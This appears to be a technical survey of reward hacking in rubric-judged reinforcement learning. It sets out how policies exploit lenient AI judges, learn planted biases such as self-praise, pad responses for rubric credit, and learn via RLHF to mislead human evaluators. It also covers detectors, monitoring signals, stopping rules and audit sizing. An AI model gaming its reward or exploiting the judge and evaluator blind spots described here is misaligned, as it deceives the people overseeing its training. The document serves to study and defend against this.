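Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science prompts it raised the late average by 7 points, whereas stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have preserved 17. The evidence that dropping criteria helps is also weak, since almost every setting ran only once. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained twice on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped, its late averages were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric.

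### Counting credits that other judges reject

A falling average shows that something is wrong, but not which criteria the policy exploits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) looked at individual criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses from checkpoints 25 steps apart.

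A criterion is newly credited at a checkpoint if the training judge marks it as met after marking it as unmet at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
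| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% on both | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of training, about two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's new credits were wrong by the panel's standard, even though its 83% agreement on medical responses might look acceptable before training. The size of this error rate is hard to interpret because a verdict that flips at random also counts as a new credit. When real gains run out, random flips make up a larger share of new credits, so the rate can rise even if the policy has stopped changing.

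HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, support the main finding. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near that score.

The judge mistakenly gave credit in three situations, which were about equally common. The response met only some of a criterion's requirements, only implied the required claim, or addressed the right topic without making the required point. These proportions hardly changed during training or between judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors. A team can therefore look for these errors before training by reading the judge's verdicts on criteria with several requirements.

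### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Panel grades at every checkpoint are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and measured how likely the same policy was to write each response without seeing the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

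$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,\text{rubric})}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})}{\text{length of } y}\right]$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same thing without the rubric as it would with the rubric. Across the four runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, $\Delta$ peaked in mid-training, close to when the panel's reward peaked, while the training judge's reward was highest at or near the end.

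This signal depends on the rubric being right. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, but other judges found that the responses had become worse.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

For that run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy's responses with the base model's on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. (The study's counts of majority votes, which leave out ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.)

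The judges also graded each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. The study didn't test this explanation by training a policy on a rebalanced rubric.

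The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because their instructions were to grade conciseness and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. They may have penalized length more than a patient or doctor would, and the study has no human verdicts on these pairs. The disagreement is strong evidence that the rubric score no longer measured overall quality as the panel judged it, but weaker evidence that the base model was better for users.

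A better judge won't fix a faulty rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly. After a separate quality check confirms the defect, the model revises the rubric so that the bad response fails. Up to seven rounds of this per prompt raised accuracy on pairs with a known better response from 70.1% to 77.1%. The same model also does the quality check, so a defect that it doesn't recognize would remain.

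### Testing a detector on planted biases

Ordinary training runs are a poor test of a detector because nobody knows when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as true quality plus a bias term and random noise:

$$r(x,y) = R(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

$B$ contains many biases, such as biases toward length, flattery and self-praise, and in practice no one can separate them. In this model, reward hacking means that the average of $B$ rises while the average of $R$ stays level or falls.

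The researchers deliberately added one bias to the reward so that it would be visible. They took an ordinary judge's score as the clean reward and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following and medical prompts, for eight combinations of task and feature.

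In six of the eight runs, the policy learned the feature, and the combined reward rose while the clean reward stalled or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to find. The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the difference between the two rewards and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

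| Run | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medical, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is among good and poor responses early in training. Within each task, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, because training on quality then also makes the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests monitoring first the features that are already more common in good responses, which usually include length.

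The detector in the last column is a language model with tools for reading and analyzing the training log. The log contains prompts, responses, rubrics and the combined score, but not the clean reward. The detector compares early and late responses, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. It cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

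These results overstate what a team could expect during training. The detector was run after the fact, with access to late responses in which the shortcut was obvious. The test also left out the two runs in which no hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Finally, each run had one planted feature with a visible pattern in the text, and a gradual loss of accuracy would be harder to find.

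### A stronger judge is still a proxy

Most of these tests treat another AI judge as the standard. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule out the possibility that the stronger judge's errors change with the policy. Li found this problem among judges of coding agents.

Suppose a stronger judge in the worked example scores short and medium responses correctly and gives padded ones 0.55. Its error on padded responses is 0.25, compared with 0.65 for the training judge.

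| Training | Training judge's average | Stronger judge's average | Gap between judges | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.529 | 0.04 | 0.524 |
| $\beta = 0.4$ | 0.598 | 0.540 | 0.06 | 0.528 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.644 | 0.552 | 0.09 | 0.523 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.20 | 0.466 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.927 | 0.554 | 0.37 | 0.327 |

The stronger judge's average is still rising at $\beta = 0.1$, where the true average is well below its starting point. A team that waited for the judge's average to fall would stop training far too late. The gap between the judges widens from the start, so it is the better warning here. If both judges overrated padding equally, the gap would stay near zero and neither signal would work.

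Real judges may share errors in this way. The panel members in Mahmoud and colleagues' study scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against labels from medical and science experts on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the training judges, scored about 80. The supposedly stronger panel agreed with experts no better than this training judge did, at least on the older GPT-4 responses used for the check.

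An outside benchmark can share the bias too. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested their policies on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses. The policy that had learned to praise itself on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, while a policy trained without the planted bias scored 8.5. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the self-praising policy scored lower, at 23.7 against 33.3. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favored self-praise.

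A second judge is more useful if it comes from a different model family and uses different instructions, because it is then less likely to make the same errors as the first. Checking whether the two judges share errors requires true labels on the current policy's responses.

### When the experts' labels get worse

Human labels can also become less accurate as the policy changes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied question answering and programming, where the researchers could check correctness separately. After ordinary RLHF, human evaluators approved wrong outputs more often, because training had rewarded whatever persuaded them.

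The researchers then trained a model by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Its outputs became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, its explanations were unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. An audit based on approval can therefore overrate a persuasive policy and underrate an accurate one.

A change in evaluators' errors can make a policy appear to improve when it has gotten worse. Suppose a policy's true success rate falls from 60% to 50%. Evaluators approve 95% of correct answers from both versions, but they approve 10% of the old version's wrong answers and 30% of the new version's. The approval rate then rises from 61% to 62.5%.

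To detect when evaluators approve wrong answers, a team needs some responses from the current policy whose correctness it can establish by a slower method, such as running code, checking every source or having several specialists work through the answer. It can mix these responses into the ordinary labeling and count how many of the wrong ones evaluators approve. Wrong answers from the starting policy are not a substitute, because training may have made the current policy's wrong answers more persuasive. Evaluators shouldn't know which policy wrote a response.

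### What to watch

Each signal misses something, so a team should track several of them.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses | What to do when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between judge and experts on fresh responses | The judge's error on what the policy now writes | Errors that experts share, and rare classes in a small batch | Refit the correction or return to an earlier checkpoint |
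| Averages of features such as length, headings and self-praise, including ones that no correction targets | A change in style | Changes in content, and whether the new style is better | Have experts grade responses with and without the feature |
| Disagreement between the training judge and a different judge | Responses that only one of them overrates | Biases that both share | Send the responses with the largest disagreement to experts |
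| Effective sample size of the labels | How far the policy has moved from the labeled responses | Changes within a bin, and whether the move was good | Label a new batch |
| Exploitation rate | Which criteria the judge credits wrongly | Missing criteria | Split or rewrite those criteria, or use a better judge |
| Self-internalization gap | When the policy stops improving on the rubric | Missing criteria | Pause and compare responses without the rubric |

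All of these need new responses from the current policy, not a frozen set of old ones.

### A stopping rule

During training, the judge's rising score always gives a reason to continue, so a team should write down its stopping rule beforehand. A workable version is:

1. At fixed intervals, such as every 25 steps, save a checkpoint and compute the cheap signals on the same few hundred prompts, which training never uses.
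2. Pause if the effective sample size falls below half the number of labels, if the gap between the two judges widens at three checks in a row, or if a feature's average leaves a range set in advance.
3. During the pause, have experts grade a random batch of current responses, mixed with some from the last checkpoint that passed.
4. Resume if the current responses are at least as good as the older ones, within sampling error, and the judge's scores still correlate positively with the experts' grades.
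5. Otherwise, return to the last checkpoint that passed. Continue from there only after fixing the judge, the rubric or the correction.

None of the three rubric studies tested a full rule like this, and the thresholds are rules of thumb. Step 3 includes older responses in case graders have become stricter or more lenient since the last batch.

### Sizing the audit

The final audit needs labels that the team did not use to train the policy or choose the checkpoint. If a team picks the best of ten checkpoints by their expert grades, the chosen checkpoint's grades are partly due to luck, and new grades for it will tend to be lower.

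A common design shows experts one response from the trained policy and one from the reference policy, and counts how often they prefer the first. If the policies are equally good, this win rate is 50%. To detect a fall from $p_0 = 0.5$ to $p_1$, the number of comparisons needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\text{power}}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

$z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Each comparison should use a different prompt.

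| True win rate | Comparisons for one audit | Comparisons per audit, if there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 85 | 145 |
| 40% | 194 | 330 |
| 45% | 783 | 1,329 |

The last column is for a team that runs the same test at ten checkpoints. At the 5% level, each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a fall when there is none, so ten independent tests have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each checkpoint at the 0.5% level reduces that chance to about 2.5% but requires more labels. Using cheap signals to decide when to call in the experts reduces the number of tests.

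A win rate measures how often a policy's responses are better, but not by how much. In the worked example at $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy wins 55% of comparisons, counting ties as half, although its average true reward is slightly lower than before training. This happens because many responses improve slightly by going from short to medium, while a few get much worse by becoming padded. At $\beta = 0.1$ the win rate is 45%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take almost 600 comparisons, even though ties reduce the number needed. If experts instead graded responses on a scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the true reward, about 100 grades per policy would be enough to detect the fall in the average. A prediction-powered estimate can reduce that number further if the judge's scores still correlate with the experts' grades.

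Rare failures need their own calculation. If a random sample of 100 responses contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.03$$

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1% requires about 300 responses with no failures. This assumes that experts recognize every failure. If they miss half of them, finding no failures in 100 responses only limits the rate to about 6%. A team worried about a particular kind of failure should also search for it among the responses with the highest judge scores, and report that search separately from the random sample.

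### What an outside reader needs

An outsider can't repeat the training run, so the audit report has to contain enough to check the conclusion without trusting the team. At a minimum, it should include:

- the exact versions and prompts of the policy, the training judge and every other judge, along with the rubrics;
- the stopping rule, with proof of when the team wrote it, and the result of every check, including those that raised no alarm;
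- how the team chose the audited prompts and responses, and which checkpoint wrote them;
- the number of expert labels, who gave them, how long they had, what they could look up, and how many known errors they approved;
- the win rate and average grade with confidence intervals, overall and for each suspected feature, with the number of labels behind each figure;
- the judge's average error on the starting policy's responses and on the final policy's;
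- the audited responses and their labels, so that someone else can grade them again.

If the team cannot publish the responses for privacy reasons, it can let an independent group draw a random sample of responses from the finished policy and have the group's own experts grade them. The group should choose the prompts itself, because a team that knows the audit prompts in advance can train on them.
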